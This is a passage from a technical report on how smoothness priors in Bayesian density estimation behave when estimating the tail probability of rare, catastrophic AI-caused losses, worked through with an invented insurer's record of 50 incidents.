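# Smoothness priors for density estimation and the probability of rare catastrophic AI failures

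## Densities, tails and the problem of too few failures

Density estimation recovers a probability distribution from a limited sample. The sample alone never determines the distribution, so every method adds some assumption. A common one is that the distribution is smooth, meaning that nearby values have similar probabilities. A smoothness prior expresses this assumption mathematically. It lets an analyst draw a continuous curve from a few dozen observations without first assuming a particular shape, such as a bell curve or an exponential.

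This problem is especially hard for analysts of AI risk, who want to estimate the probability of a very severe failure from a record that contains few such failures or none. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that historical data can be sparse or absent, particularly for risks of low probability and high severity. It suggests that expert judgement may have to replace the data, but adds that the limits of such judgement for frontier AI remain underexplored. A smoothness prior seems less subjective than expert judgement. An analyst would fit a smooth curve to the smaller failures and extrapolate it to estimate the probability of a very severe one.

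### Fifty losses

In this invented example, an insurer has a list of 50 incidents in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, with the loss from each in dollars. Most of the losses are between $20,000 and $2 million, and 48 are below $10 million. The other two are $12 million and $20 million. The insurer wants to know the chance that the next incident will cost more than $1 billion.

The density of the loss x is a function, P(x), whose area over a range is the probability that a loss falls in that range. If the area under P(x) between $100,000 and $1 million is 0.5, then half of all incidents cost between those amounts. The exceedance probability of a level is the probability of a loss above that level, which is the area under P(x) to the right of it. The bulk is the range where most observations fall, here roughly $20,000 to $2 million. The tail is the range of large values where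 few or none fall, here above about $10 million. The insurer's level of $1 billion is 50 times the largest loss on the list. Nobody observes P(x) directly, so the insurer has to estimate it from the 50 losses, and we call that estimate Q(x).

Maximum likelihood, the obvious way to estimate Q(x) from the 50 losses, breaks down if the shape of Q(x) is unrestricted. The method is to choose the Q(x) under which the observed losses are most probable. For independent losses, that is the Q(x) with the largest product Q(x₁)Q(x₂)…Q(x₅₀). This works well if the candidates are all bell curves, because a single bell curve cannot peak at 50 places. But if any shape is allowed, we can put a narrow peak of width ε and area 1/50 over each loss. Each peak has height 1/(50ε), so the product is (1/(50ε))⁵⁰, and halving the width multiplies it by 2⁵⁰, about a million billion. Narrower peaks always give a larger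 product, so no best estimate exists, and in the limit Q(x) is 50 infinitely thin spikes. *Density estimation with non-parametric methods* and *ICS for complex data with application to outlier detection for density data* (2025) both give this unbounded likelihood as the reason for adding a penalty on roughness. The spike estimate assigns probability zero to a loss of $1 billion, and also to a loss between $150,000 and $151,000 if none of the 50 fell in that range.

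More data would not cure this, since 5,000 losses would produce 5,000 spikes. Bialek, Callan and Strong (1996), in *Field Theories for Learning Probability Distributions*, start from the general point that no finite number of examples determines a whole function, and they turn to Bayes' rule. A prior is a probability distribution over the candidate densities themselves, before any data. The posterior is the same kind of distribution after the data, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

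posterior weight of Q ∝ Q(x₁)Q(x₂)…Q(x_N) × prior weight of Q

A smoothness prior gives less weight to densities whose logarithm changes quickly, and the usual penalty grows with the square of the logarithm's slope or of a higher derivative. The row of spikes still fits the data best, but its prior weight is too small for it to be chosen. Some statisticians avoid priors and instead subtract a roughness penalty from the log-likelihood. *NeuroPMD* (2025), citing a 1971 paper by Good and Gaskins, notes that the density that maximises this penalised likelihood is also the most probable one under a matching smoothness prior.

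Smoothness is a modest assumption in the bulk of the distribution. If the list has losses at $140,000 and $160,000, a smooth Q(x) cannot drop to zero at $150,000 and rise again, and few people would want it to.

### Frequency, severity and elicitation probability

The density of losses covers only part of what people mean when they ask how likely an AI catastrophe is. It describes severity, that is, how large the loss is once an incident has happened. How often incidents happen is a different quantity. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, keep the two apart with a standard model from insurance, the compound Poisson process. The total loss up to time t is

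X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) counts the incidents, which arrive at random at a steady average rate, and each Z is a loss that comes independently from one severity distribution. If the insurer's 50 incidents took five years to accumulate, the frequency is ten a year. If 1% of incidents cost more than $1 billion, the insurer should expect one such loss a decade. Let AI use grow until there are a hundred incidents a year, with the same severity, and the expectation becomes one a year. The density of losses would look exactly the same before and after.

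Estimating severity requires data on losses, while estimating frequency requires the dates of failures and some measure of exposure, such as the number of systems in use or queries answered. Exposure matters because 50 failures in a thousand deployments is a much higher rate than 50 in a million.

Carpenter and colleagues raise a problem with estimating severity that more record-keeping would not solve. Their model needs a loss distribution, and specifying one requires some idea of what can go wrong. With frontier AI, they argue, many harms have not yet happened and nobody has thought of them. Fitting a curve to past losses means assuming that a future catastrophe will be a larger version of a familiar incident, when it may be a different kind of event.

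Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define elicitation probability as the probability that an output sampled from a model in response to one fixed query shows a stated behaviour, for example usable instructions for making chlorine gas. Researchers can measure it in the laboratory by sending the same query thousands of times and counting the outputs that show the behaviour. A single output shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time, so two queries that both look safe on one try can have very different elicitation probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. They found that 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer with one response per request, and 74% drew at least one with 10,000 responses per request.

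Several steps separate an elicitation probability from an incident rate. Angell and colleagues calculate that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful output per query would give one a day on average if it received a million queries a day. That figure depends on the mix of queries people send, which is why the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines its target as the probability of catastrophic behaviour over a stated distribution of inputs. A harmful output then becomes an incident, with a loss that can be recorded, only if someone acts on it and the action succeeds.

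Risk models for AI multiply several factors together. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the frequency of triggering events by the probability that the whole sequence of steps follows and by the resulting harm. The insurance proposal *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) multiplies severity, probability and usage. A developer can measure elicitation probabilities immediately, but can measure frequency and severity only after harm has occurred and someone has recorded it. Murray and colleagues report that data on realised harm are scarce, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that tests close to real-world conditions are intractable.

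A smoothness prior needs a continuous scale, such as losses across incidents or elicitation probabilities across queries. A one-off event that either happens or does not has no such scale. Alon Orlitsky, an electrical engineer at the University of California, San Diego, made a similar distinction in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022). He held that nobody can predict a binary event such as a nuclear war next year, but that rigorous results are possible for rare events within a large domain, as in predicting which of 12,000 cities will suffer a terrorist attack.

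### The bound that needs no smoothness

Some conclusions follow from a clean record without any assumption about the shape of a density. Take n independent trials, each with the same unknown failure probability p. The chance of no failure in all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. As p rises this chance falls, and at some point a clean record becomes too surprising to believe. By convention that point is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

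Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 1,500 trials and no failure, the 95% upper bound is 3/1,500, or 0.2%. If the true probability were higher, fewer than one in twenty runs of 1,500 trials would have no failures. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged this rule on surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero, and credited it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule is accurate enough even for small samples. At n = 20 it gives 15%, and the exact calculation gives 14%.

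*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the bound to safety tests of language models. No harmful output in 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench test, gives an upper bound of 0.57%, and none in 2,100 gives 0.14%. These bounds are informative about common failures but weak for rare ones. A model that fails once in 10,000 prompts has about a 95% chance of producing no failures in a 520-prompt test. This weakness matters more in deployment, where Jones and colleagues put traffic at billions of queries a day. At one billion, a clean run of 1,500 test queries is compatible with two million failures daily.

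Showing that a failure probability is very small this way takes an impractical amount of testing. Murray and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. If each hour counts as a trial, the 3/n rule requires three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

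Adding a prior can give a lower number, but much of the answer then comes from the prior, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for medical imaging and none has a serious reaction. The 3/n rule gives 1.8%. A prior centred on the old agent's known risk of 0.15% brings the 95% point down to 0.11%, sixteen times lower. They also try a range of symmetric priors, including those usually called noninformative, and get anything from 1.8% to almost zero from the same data.

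None of the insurer's 50 incidents cost more than $1 billion, so n is 50 and the exact bound is 5.8%. At ten incidents a year, the list is compatible with anything from no billion-dollar losses to an average of one every 21 months.

### Past the last observation

A smoothness prior is attractive because it might narrow that range. It demonstrably helps between data points, where there are observations on both sides, but it may not help beyond the last data point, where all the observations are on one side.

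In the insurer's record, two losses in 50, or 4%, exceed $10 million. In many heavy-tailed records, the probability that a loss exceeds x falls like x to the power minus a, where a is the tail index. $1 billion is a hundred times $10 million, so the probability of exceeding it is 4% divided by 100, or one incident in 2,500, if a is 1. If a is 2, it is one in 250,000; if a is 0.5, one in 250. At ten incidents a year, the average waits are 250 years, 25,000 years and 25 years. These curves are all smooth and all pass through the same 4%, so smoothness alone does not exclude any of them, and two large losses are far too few to show which is right. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, exists largely to make the choice of curve less arbitrary.

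*Density estimation on small datasets* (Chen, Tareen and Kinney, 2018) reports a related problem with a smoothness prior applied to a simulated sample of 30 points. The paper divides the range of x into data-rich and data-poor regions, with the border roughly where the density falls to 1/(NL), for N observations over a range of length L. The observations constrain the estimate about equally from above and below in the data-rich region, but the uncertainty is lopsided in the data-poor region. There, a standard approximation that is harmless in the bulk produced candidate densities with substantial probability far from any observation. Chen and colleagues could correct the approximation, but this added no data to the data-poor region, which is the kind of region where the insurer's $1 billion lies.

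Even a perfect answer about shape would leave two other assumptions, one of which is independence. The 3/n rule multiplies (1 − p) by itself n times, and Bayes' rule for densities multiplies Q(x₁) by Q(x₂) and so on. Both steps are valid only if one event does not make another more likely. If 30 of the 50 incidents trace back to a single faulty release of one model, the list is more like 21 observations than 50, and the upper bound rises from 5.8% to about 13%. Kaur finds the same effect in safety tests, which tend to contain many paraphrases of a few templates. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1 within families, a test provides about as much information as an independent test 29% of its size. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a nuclear plant's protection system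 as their example and conclude that assuming independent, identically distributed tests can make reliability claims extremely optimistic. The problem is even larger in insurance, because when many firms rely on one upstream model and it fails, they all have losses at the same time (*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, 2026).

The other assumption is stability over time, meaning that the next incident comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones. A density can be smooth in every year and still change from one year to the next. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that tables of AI losses will go out of date quickly for this reason. A clean safety test has a similar weakness. Kaur shows that it places no upper limit on harm in deployment unless something links the test prompts to the prompts users will send. At the National Academies workshop, a participant named Barrett recommended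 repeating such calculations as systems evolve. That is sensible advice, but it leaves fewer incidents to calculate from. If the insurer drops every incident that involved a retired model and has 15 left, none of them above $1 billion, the upper bound goes back up to 18%.

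## How a smoothness prior turns a finite sample into a density

If the insurer's 50 losses are independent and all come from one unchanging distribution, a smoothness prior gives a definite estimate of the density and formulas for its error in the range where the losses lie. Bialek and colleagues derived both with methods from physics, treating the unknown density as a field, which is a quantity with a value at every point.

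Losses that span several powers of ten are easier to handle on a logarithmic scale. From here on, x is the base-10 logarithm of the loss in dollars, so $100,000 is x = 5 and $1 million is x = 6. The prior penalises densities that change rapidly with x, so measuring x in dollars instead would give a different estimate.

### From the prior to an equation

A density can never be negative, and an exponential guarantees this:

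Q(x) = exp(−φ(x)) / ℓ

The function φ(x) can take any real value, and a high φ means a low probability. The smoothness scale ℓ has the same units as x. It appears here only to give Q the right units, but it also sets the strength of the penalty in the prior:

prior weight of φ ∝ exp[ −(ℓ/2) ∫ (φ′)² dx ]

Here φ′ is the slope of φ, which is minus the slope of ln Q. Because the slope is squared, a sudden change reduces the weight more than the same change spread over a longer distance. If ln Q falls by 2, the exponent is −2ℓ when the fall is spread over a distance of 1 and −20ℓ when it is spread over 0.1. With ℓ = 1, the gradual fall has a relative weight of 0.14 and the sudden one about 2 in a billion. The prior also gives zero weight to any φ for which the total area under Q differs from 1.

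The likelihood of N independent losses is Q(x₁)Q(x₂)…Q(x_N), which is proportional to exp(−Σφ(xᵢ)). Multiplying by the prior and taking the negative logarithm gives

S = (ℓ/2) ∫ (φ′)² dx + Σ φ(xᵢ)

and the most probable φ is the one that makes S smallest while keeping the area under Q equal to 1. The sum is small if φ is low, and so the density high, at every observed loss. The integral is small if φ changes gradually. The area constraint prevents φ from being low everywhere.

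At the minimum, a tiny change in φ at any point leaves S unchanged. Working this out, with a Lagrange multiplier for the area constraint, gives the equation for the most probable φ:

ℓ φ″(x) = Σ δ(x − xᵢ) − N Q(x)

The left side is ℓ times the rate at which the slope of φ changes. Each δ(x − xᵢ) is an infinitely thin spike of area 1 at one observed loss, so the area under the spikes in any interval is the number of losses observed there. The area under N Q(x) in the same interval is the number that the estimate predicts. (The multiplier has to equal N, because otherwise the slope of φ could not be zero at both ends of the line.)

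Across any interval, ℓ times the change in the slope of φ equals the observed number of losses minus the number Q predicts. If Q predicts five losses in an interval that contains eight, the slope of ln Q falls by 3/ℓ across it, which creates a bump. A larger ℓ makes the bump gentler. The slope of ln Q drops by 1/ℓ at each single loss, and ln Q curves upward between losses, so its graph looks like a tent that sags between its poles.

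The equation is hard to solve by hand because Q is an exponential of φ, so analysts solve it numerically on a grid. Fitting a smooth curve through measurements with Gaussian errors requires only linear algebra, but Lemm's *Bayesian Field Theory* explains that linear algebra is not enough for density estimation, because a density must be positive and have unit area.

### The smoothing width

To find how far the influence of one loss extends, Bialek and colleagues write the estimate as the true density with a small error and keep only the terms proportional to that error. The influence of a loss then dies away exponentially with distance, over a length of about

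w(x) = √( ℓ / (N P(x)) )

The estimate at x is in effect a weighted average of the data around x. A loss at distance w counts 37% as much as a loss at x itself, and one at distance 3w counts 5% as much.

Most of the insurer's losses fall within two units of x, so P(x) there is about 0.5. With ℓ = 1, w is √(1/(50 × 0.5)), or 0.2, which is a factor of 1.6 in dollars, so the estimate at $100,000 depends mainly on losses between about $63,000 and $158,000. Where P(x) is only 0.05, w is 0.63, a factor of more than four in dollars. The estimate averages over a wider range where data are sparse, whereas the simplest kernel methods use the same width everywhere.

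Both the random and the systematic error in the estimate depend on w. The random error comes from chance variation in the sample and has a typical relative size of 1/(2√n), where n = N P(x) w is the expected number of losses in one smoothing width. Here n is 5, so the error is 22%. The systematic error, or bias, comes from the averaging, which lowers peaks and raises troughs. Its relative size is w² times the second derivative of ln P. (The published formula has the opposite sign, but the sign given here follows from the paper's own equation for the error.) If the true density is a bell curve in x with a standard deviation of 0.5, then w at the peak is 0.16 and the estimated peak is on average about 10% too low.

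Raising ℓ from 1 to 4 doubles w, which reduces the random error from 22% to 16% but quadruples the bias. These formulas are approximations for large N, so with 50 losses they give only rough estimates of these errors. They do not apply beyond the largest loss.

### Choosing the smoothness scale

The insurer has no obvious reason to prefer ℓ = 1 to ℓ = 4. It cannot choose the value that fits best, because the fit keeps improving as ℓ approaches zero and the row of spikes returns. Bialek and colleagues instead calculate the evidence for each ℓ, which is the probability of the data averaged over all the densities that the prior allows at that ℓ. For large N,

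ln evidence ≈ ln likelihood of the best Q − (ℓ/2) ∫ (φ′)² dx − ½ ∫ dx / w(x)

The last integral is the number of smoothing widths that fit side by side across the range, which is the number of independent bins the estimate uses. The factor exp(−½ × number of bins) is called the Occam factor. A small ℓ spreads the prior over many jagged densities, most of which fit the data badly, and averaging over them multiplies the evidence by about 0.6 for each bin.

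Across the bulk of the insurer's data, ℓ = 1 gives ten bins and an Occam factor of 0.7%, while ℓ = 4 gives five bins and an Occam factor of 8%. The smaller ℓ therefore has the higher evidence only if its best density has a likelihood more than twelve times as high, after accounting for the roughness penalty.

The same trade-off determines how ℓ grows with the sample. If P is smooth, the best Q is close to it, and the penalty is roughly proportional to ℓ. The number of bins is proportional to √(N/ℓ). The evidence is highest where these two costs are of similar size, so ℓ is proportional to √(N/ℓ), which gives

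ℓ ∝ N^(1/3)

The smoothing width √(ℓ/N) then shrinks as N^(−1/3). The number of losses within one width grows as N × N^(−1/3) = N^(2/3). The relative random error falls as the inverse square root of this number, which is N^(−1/3). The bias falls faster, as N^(−2/3).

Halving the error therefore takes eight times the data. The insurer would need 400 incidents instead of 50, which at ten a year means waiting another 35 years. If it knew that the density was a bell curve and had to estimate only the centre and spread, the error would fall as N^(−1/2) and 200 incidents would be enough. It needs the other 200 because it leaves the shape open. *Predictability, complexity and learning* explains that learning a density this way means building a more detailed description, with effectively more parameters, as data accumulate. Here, eight times the data doubles the number of bins.

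### More dimensions and higher penalty orders

An insurer might want the joint density of two quantities, such as the loss and the number of people affected. Penalising the slope fails in two dimensions because it allows functions so rough that the density at a single point has no finite value. Bialek and colleagues penalise the m-th derivative instead, where m is the penalty order, and show that the method works in D dimensions if 2m is greater than D. The relative error then falls as N to the power −m/(2m + D).

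| Dimensions (D) | Penalty order (m) | Relative error falls as | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | N^(−1/3) | 8 times as much |
| 1 | 2 | N^(−2/5) | 5.7 times |
| 1 | 3 | N^(−3/7) | 5 times |
| 2 | 2 | N^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 3 | 2 | N^(−2/7) | 11 times |
| 10 | 6 | N^(−3/11) | 13 times |

Because 2m must exceed D, the exponent is always steeper than −1/4, and halving the error never takes more than 16 times the data. This avoids the usual difficulty of learning in many dimensions only by assuming more smoothness with each added dimension, and the true density may not be that smooth.

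Mathematicians have since proved rates of this form without the physicists' approximations. *Bayesian inference with rescaled Gaussian process priors* (2007) proves that, for a broad family of suitably rescaled priors on the log density, the posterior converges to a true density of smoothness α at the rate N^(−α/(1+2α)), perhaps up to logarithmic factors. No method can achieve a faster rate than this in the worst case. For α = 1 it is N^(−1/3). Kim, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Rank Logistic Gaussian Processes with Exact Likelihood for Conditional Density Estimation*, prove the corresponding two-dimensional rate, N^(−α/(2α+2)), up to a logarithmic factor. They measure error by the Hellinger distance, which compares two densities over their whole range, so a region that holds a millionth of the probability barely affects it.

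How fast the estimate approaches the true density depends on how closely the prior's smoothness matches the density's. *Increasing domain asymptotics for covariate-based nonparametric Bayesian intensity estimation* (2026) studies event frequency, the counterpart of the insurer's incident frequency, and finds the fastest guaranteed learning rate when the two levels of smoothness match exactly. *Adaptive Bayesian Estimation of Conditional Densities Based on Orthogonal Polynomials* (2026) proves that a prior mixing several levels of smoothness can reach the right rate even if the analyst doesn't know the true level. But the posterior does not identify a unique level, because the smoothness classes are nested and one density can belong to several. A good estimate where most of the probability lies therefore does not establish how smooth the density is.

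### Simulations with known answers

Nemenman and Bialek (2002), in *Occam factors and model-independent Bayesian learning of continuous distributions*, tested the method on artificial densities. They drew a target density from the prior with m = 1, sampled N points from it, and compared the estimate with the target. They restricted x to a finite interval whose ends join, so the targets had no tails. In one run with ℓ = 0.2, the estimate resembled the target after 10 points and was hard to distinguish from it after 10,000.

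Their measure of error was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra cost of encoding a new data point with the estimate instead of the true density. It is zero when the two are identical, and for small errors it is about half the mean squared relative error. If ℓ stays fixed, theory predicts a divergence proportional to 1/√(ℓN). The curves fitted to their averaged runs were close to this:

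| Smoothness scale ℓ | Fitted divergence |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.54 × N^(−0.483) |
| 0.2 | 0.83 × N^(−0.493) |
| 0.05 | 1.64 × N^(−0.507) |

The prediction is that an eightfold smaller ℓ raises the curve by √8, or 2.8. The fitted curves differ by a factor of 3.0.

A squared error that falls as N^(−1/2) means a relative error that falls as N^(−1/4), which is slower than the N^(−1/3) in the 1996 paper. Typical densities drawn from this prior are jagged, whereas the 1996 calculation of the best ℓ was implicitly based on a much smoother target density.

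Next, Nemenman and Bialek tested the method with the wrong prior. They fixed ℓ at 0.2 but drew targets with ℓ at 0.4 or 0.05. The divergence still fell at almost the same rate as with the right ℓ, and the curves were 4% and 16% higher, differences too small to be significant. For targets of order 2, which are smoother than typical draws from the prior, the estimates at first contained too much detail, but this had disappeared by about 300 points. If the insurer's problem resembled this one, 50 losses would be too few to remove the excess detail, and some of the bumps in its estimate would be spurious.

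Estimates for rough targets, of order 0.8, 0.6 and 0, were much worse and still far from the truth after 100,000 points. At order 0.8, the fitted curve gives a divergence of about 0.018 at that sample size, six times the value for targets that match the prior. The method never overfitted these targets, and its error fell steadily. It recovered the large features but averaged out the fine ones, because with ℓ fixed it could not shrink the smoothing width fast enough to recover them.

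Choosing ℓ from the data helps with this. For targets of order k below 1.5, Nemenman and Bialek calculate that the best ℓ scales as N^((k−1)/k), so it settles at a constant for k = 1 and shrinks as N^(−1/4) for k = 0.8. It grows as N^(1/3) only for targets of order 1.5 or more. Their simulations agreed with these predictions, and the divergence fell faster than with ℓ fixed for both rough and smooth targets. They advise caution about these simulations because the amount of computation required limited them to single runs. In some runs with few points, the evidence kept rising as ℓ increased, so no finite value was best.

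One result supports using a smoothness prior even when it is the wrong model. Each target in the first experiments was a sum of 1,000 waves, with about 2,000 parameters. Even a rough direct fit of those parameters would take well over 2,000 points, but the smoothness prior gave good estimates of the targets from 1,000 points.

### Moments and the maximum entropy limit

With penalty order m = 1, the prior favours a flat density, which is an odd default for losses. A higher m changes that default. Kinney (2014), in *Unification of field theory and maximum entropy methods for learning probability densities*, analyses the prior for any whole number m on an interval of length L. Earlier papers had required the density to be equal at both ends, and Kinney shows that the equation has a unique solution without that condition.

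A higher order also forces certain averages of the estimate to equal those of the sample. Take the most probable φ and add a tiny multiple of xᵏ, where k is less than m. The m-th derivative of xᵏ is zero, so the penalty does not change. S as a whole cannot change either, because φ is at the minimum, and this is possible only if

∫ Q(x) xᵏ dx = (x₁ᵏ + x₂ᵏ + … + x_Nᵏ) / N  for k = 1, …, m − 1

These averages are the moments of the sample. With m = 2 the estimate has exactly the sample's mean, and with m = 3 it also has exactly the sample's variance. The estimate therefore has the same errors in those moments as the sample, and changing ℓ can't correct them. If the logarithms of the insurer's losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean of 50 of them typically differs from the true mean by 0.07, or about 18% in dollars.

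As ℓ goes to infinity, the prior excludes every φ whose m-th derivative is not zero, leaving only polynomials of degree at most m − 1. For m = 1 the density is uniform across the interval, for m = 2 it is an exponential curve, and for m = 3 its logarithm is a parabola, which gives a bell curve if the parabola opens downward. Kinney recognised these as maximum entropy densities. Entropy measures how spread out a density is, and a maximum entropy density reproduces the chosen moments while adding as little other structure as possible.

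The insurer can use this to test whether its data justify anything more complicated than a bell curve. It sets m = 3 and calculates the evidence at every ℓ. If the evidence is highest at infinite ℓ, a bell curve is enough. Kinney tried this on simulated samples of 100 points. When the points came from a bell curve, the evidence was highest at infinite ℓ in about 64% of samples. When they came from an equal mixture of two bell curves, that share fell sharply as the two curves were moved apart. The test rejects a true bell curve rather often, in more than a third of these samples, but the density it then returned still had the sample's mean and variance.

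Kinney's *Rapid and deterministic estimation of probability densities using scale-free field theories* (2014) compared methods on 100 random targets, each a sum of five bell curves. Here too the higher orders did better, with orders 2 and 3 substantially more accurate than order 1. They also outperformed a standard kernel method, and did at least as well as a method that assumed the right family, a mixture of bell curves. Kinney suggests that order 1 probably did worse because targets like these are very smooth, which favours a high m.

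Anyone comparing these papers should check how each one defines ℓ. The 1996 paper, Nemenman and Bialek, and Kinney's paper on rapid estimation all multiply the one-dimensional penalty by ℓ^(2m−1). Kinney's paper on maximum entropy multiplies it by ℓ^(2m)/L instead. To convert, set

(ℓ in the 1996 convention)^(2m−1) = (ℓ in the maximum entropy paper)^(2m) / L

With m = 1 and an interval of length 10, a length scale of 2 in the maximum entropy paper corresponds to 0.4 in the 1996 convention. A length scale that grows as N^(1/3) in the 1996 convention grows as N^(1/6) in the maximum entropy paper's convention. Kim and colleagues write one of their priors with an inverse length scale, so a larger value of that parameter means a rougher density.

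### Penalties in statistics, before and since

Statisticians had reached similar estimates earlier. In 1971, Good and Gaskins penalised changes in the square root of the density instead of its logarithm. De Montricher, Tapia and Thompson, in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Probability Densities by Penalty Function Methods*, proved that Good and Gaskins's estimates exist and are unique, and that one of them is made of exponential pieces that join only at the data points. In 1978, Leonard put a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over random curves, on the log density. In 1982, Silverman penalised the m-th derivative of the log density, which gave the same function that Kinney later minimised. Kinney credits Silverman with this, but notes that without a Bayesian interpretation of the penalty there was no reason to calculate the evidence, and so no principled way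 to choose ℓ.

Leonard's version, now called the logistic Gaussian process, is widely used. *Scalable Logistic Gaussian Process Density Regression with Kinetic Langevin Sampling* (2026) calls it the classical Bayesian model for estimating the redshifts of galaxies from their colours. Much recent work is about computation, because the area under the exponential of a random curve usually has no exact formula. Kim and colleagues make the log density piecewise linear so that the area can be calculated exactly, and apply the method to brain scans.

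Some current methods use cross-validation instead of the Occam factor. Škorňa and Machalová (2026), in *Penalized likelihood estimation of probability density functions using compositional splines*, use it to choose the strength of the penalty. They split the sample into several parts, fit the density to all but one, and score it by the probability it gives to the part left out. They repeat this for each part and each candidate strength, and keep the strength with the best score. Chen, Kock and colleagues (2026), in *Logistic Gaussian process density regression*, also set their length scales by cross-validation. If the insurer's 50 losses were split into ten parts, each score would be based on five losses, almost all from the bulk.

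Neither cross-validation over ℓ nor the 1996 evidence formula determines which derivative to penalise. *ICS for complex data with application to outlier detection for density data* uses m = 3 so that heavy smoothing leads to the bell-curve family, which is a choice about what the estimate should look like when the data provide little information. That choice can matter more than the prior's scale. *Scalable Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference of Free Energy Landscapes and Emission Functions* (2026) estimates the energy landscapes of physical systems, which play the same role as φ. In its simulated tests, changing the scale of the prior had virtually no effect on the result, while changing the smoothness order had a larger effect. In 2014, Kinney considered the choice of prior the main obstacle to a definitive method, even in one dimension, and expected different kinds of data to need qualitatively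 different priors.

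## What the same prior predicts beyond the largest observed value

The equation for the most probable density holds at every x, including values larger than any in the sample. Solving it there gives the prior's forecast for the tail, which Bialek and colleagues include in a footnote. Above the largest observation, the estimated density falls as the inverse square of x, at a height that depends on ℓ and N. The derivation allows x to be any quantity, such as a loss in dollars or the logarithm of that loss. Later in this report, the choice between those two changes the answer by a factor of more than a hundred.

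### The inverse-square tail

Above the largest observation there are no spikes, so the equation reduces to ℓφ″ = −NQ. Since φ is minus ln Q plus a constant, this is

(ln Q)″ = (N/ℓ) Q

Multiplying both sides by the slope of ln Q and integrating gives

½ [(ln Q)′]² = (N/ℓ) Q

with no constant, because both the slope and the density go to zero at infinity. The density is falling, so its slope is the negative root, (ln Q)′ = −√(2NQ/ℓ). It follows that 1/√Q rises at the constant rate √(N/2ℓ), which makes it a straight line in x, and so

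Q(x) = 2ℓ / (N (x − c)²)

Here c is the point where the straight line would reach zero. Its value makes Q continuous at the largest observation, and far out it hardly matters. The area to the right of x is then

exceedance probability of x = 2ℓ / (N (x − c))

The estimate has a tail index of 1 whatever the true tail is. The estimated probability of a loss larger than x falls as 1/x whether the losses come from a bell curve or from a power law with an index of 0.5. A tail index of 1 also means an infinite mean, so an insurer using this estimate would calculate an infinite expected loss from any record of losses, however mild.

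Far out, the exceedance probability is proportional to ℓ, which the analyst chooses by maximising the evidence. Bialek and colleagues work out where the maximum lies for large N:

ℓ = N^(1/3) × [ (5/8) ∫ √P dx / ∫ ((ln P)′)² dx ]^(2/3)

The insurer can evaluate these integrals only where it has observed losses, so in practice the bulk of the data determines ℓ, which then determines the height of the tail.

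The formula also fails for many tails. If P has a power-law tail with index a, then √P falls as x to the power −(a + 1)/2, and the area under it is finite only if a is greater than 1. If P is an exponential or a bell curve, the slope of ln P does not approach zero in the tail, so the other integral is infinite and the formula gives ℓ = 0. An insurer working with logarithms has this second problem, because a power law in dollars is an exponential on a logarithmic scale. Neither problem arises on a bounded interval.

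The estimate has a similar defect. In its inverse-square tail, the smoothing width is (x − c)/√2, which grows in proportion to the distance from c. Every tenfold increase in that distance adds about three empty bins to the Occam factor, so the total grows without limit. Bialek and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation fails far outside the data. They argue that this hardly affects the choice of ℓ, because the total probability in that region shrinks as N grows. That is a good answer for someone estimating the bulk of the distribution, but the insurer needs to know the probability in that region.

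### The effect of the scale of measurement

Suppose an analyst has 50 values, the largest being 10, and the estimate with ℓ = 1 has a density of 0.02 at 10. Then x − c at the largest value is √(2/(50 × 0.02)), or 1.41, so c is 8.59. The estimated probability of exceeding 10 is 0.04/1.41, or 2.8%, which is reasonable for the largest of 50 values. The probability of exceeding 1,000, a hundred times the largest value, is 0.04/991, or about 0.004%.

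The result changes if the analyst first takes natural logarithms of the same data and keeps N, ℓ and the density of 0.02 at the largest value unchanged. A value a hundred times larger is then only 4.6 units further on. The probability of exceeding it is 0.04/(1.41 + 4.61), or about 0.7%, which is 165 times higher than on the original scale. Converting the original density to the new scale makes it 0.2 and gives a probability of 0.8%.

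For the insurer, x is again the base-10 logarithm of the loss. A bell curve centred on $200,000, with a standard deviation of one power of ten, fits the insurer's list of losses fairly well. The curve puts 4.5% of losses above $10 million, compared with two of the 50 on the list, and its density at the largest loss is 0.054. If the smooth estimate has the same density at that point and ℓ = 1, the probability that the next incident will cost more than $1 billion is 1.6%. The probability is 0.5% with ℓ = ¼ and 4.7% with ℓ = 4.

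The exceedance probability falls as 1/x, where x is the logarithm of the loss, so in dollars it falls more slowly than any power law. With ℓ = 1, the estimate gives a 0.5% chance that the next incident will cost more than $100 trillion, roughly the annual output of the world economy.

### How far the error formula applies

The expected number of observations in one smoothing width, N P(x) w(x), equals √(N P(x) ℓ). Substituting this for n in the random error 1/(2√n) gives

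relative random error = 1 / (2 (N P(x) ℓ)^(1/4))

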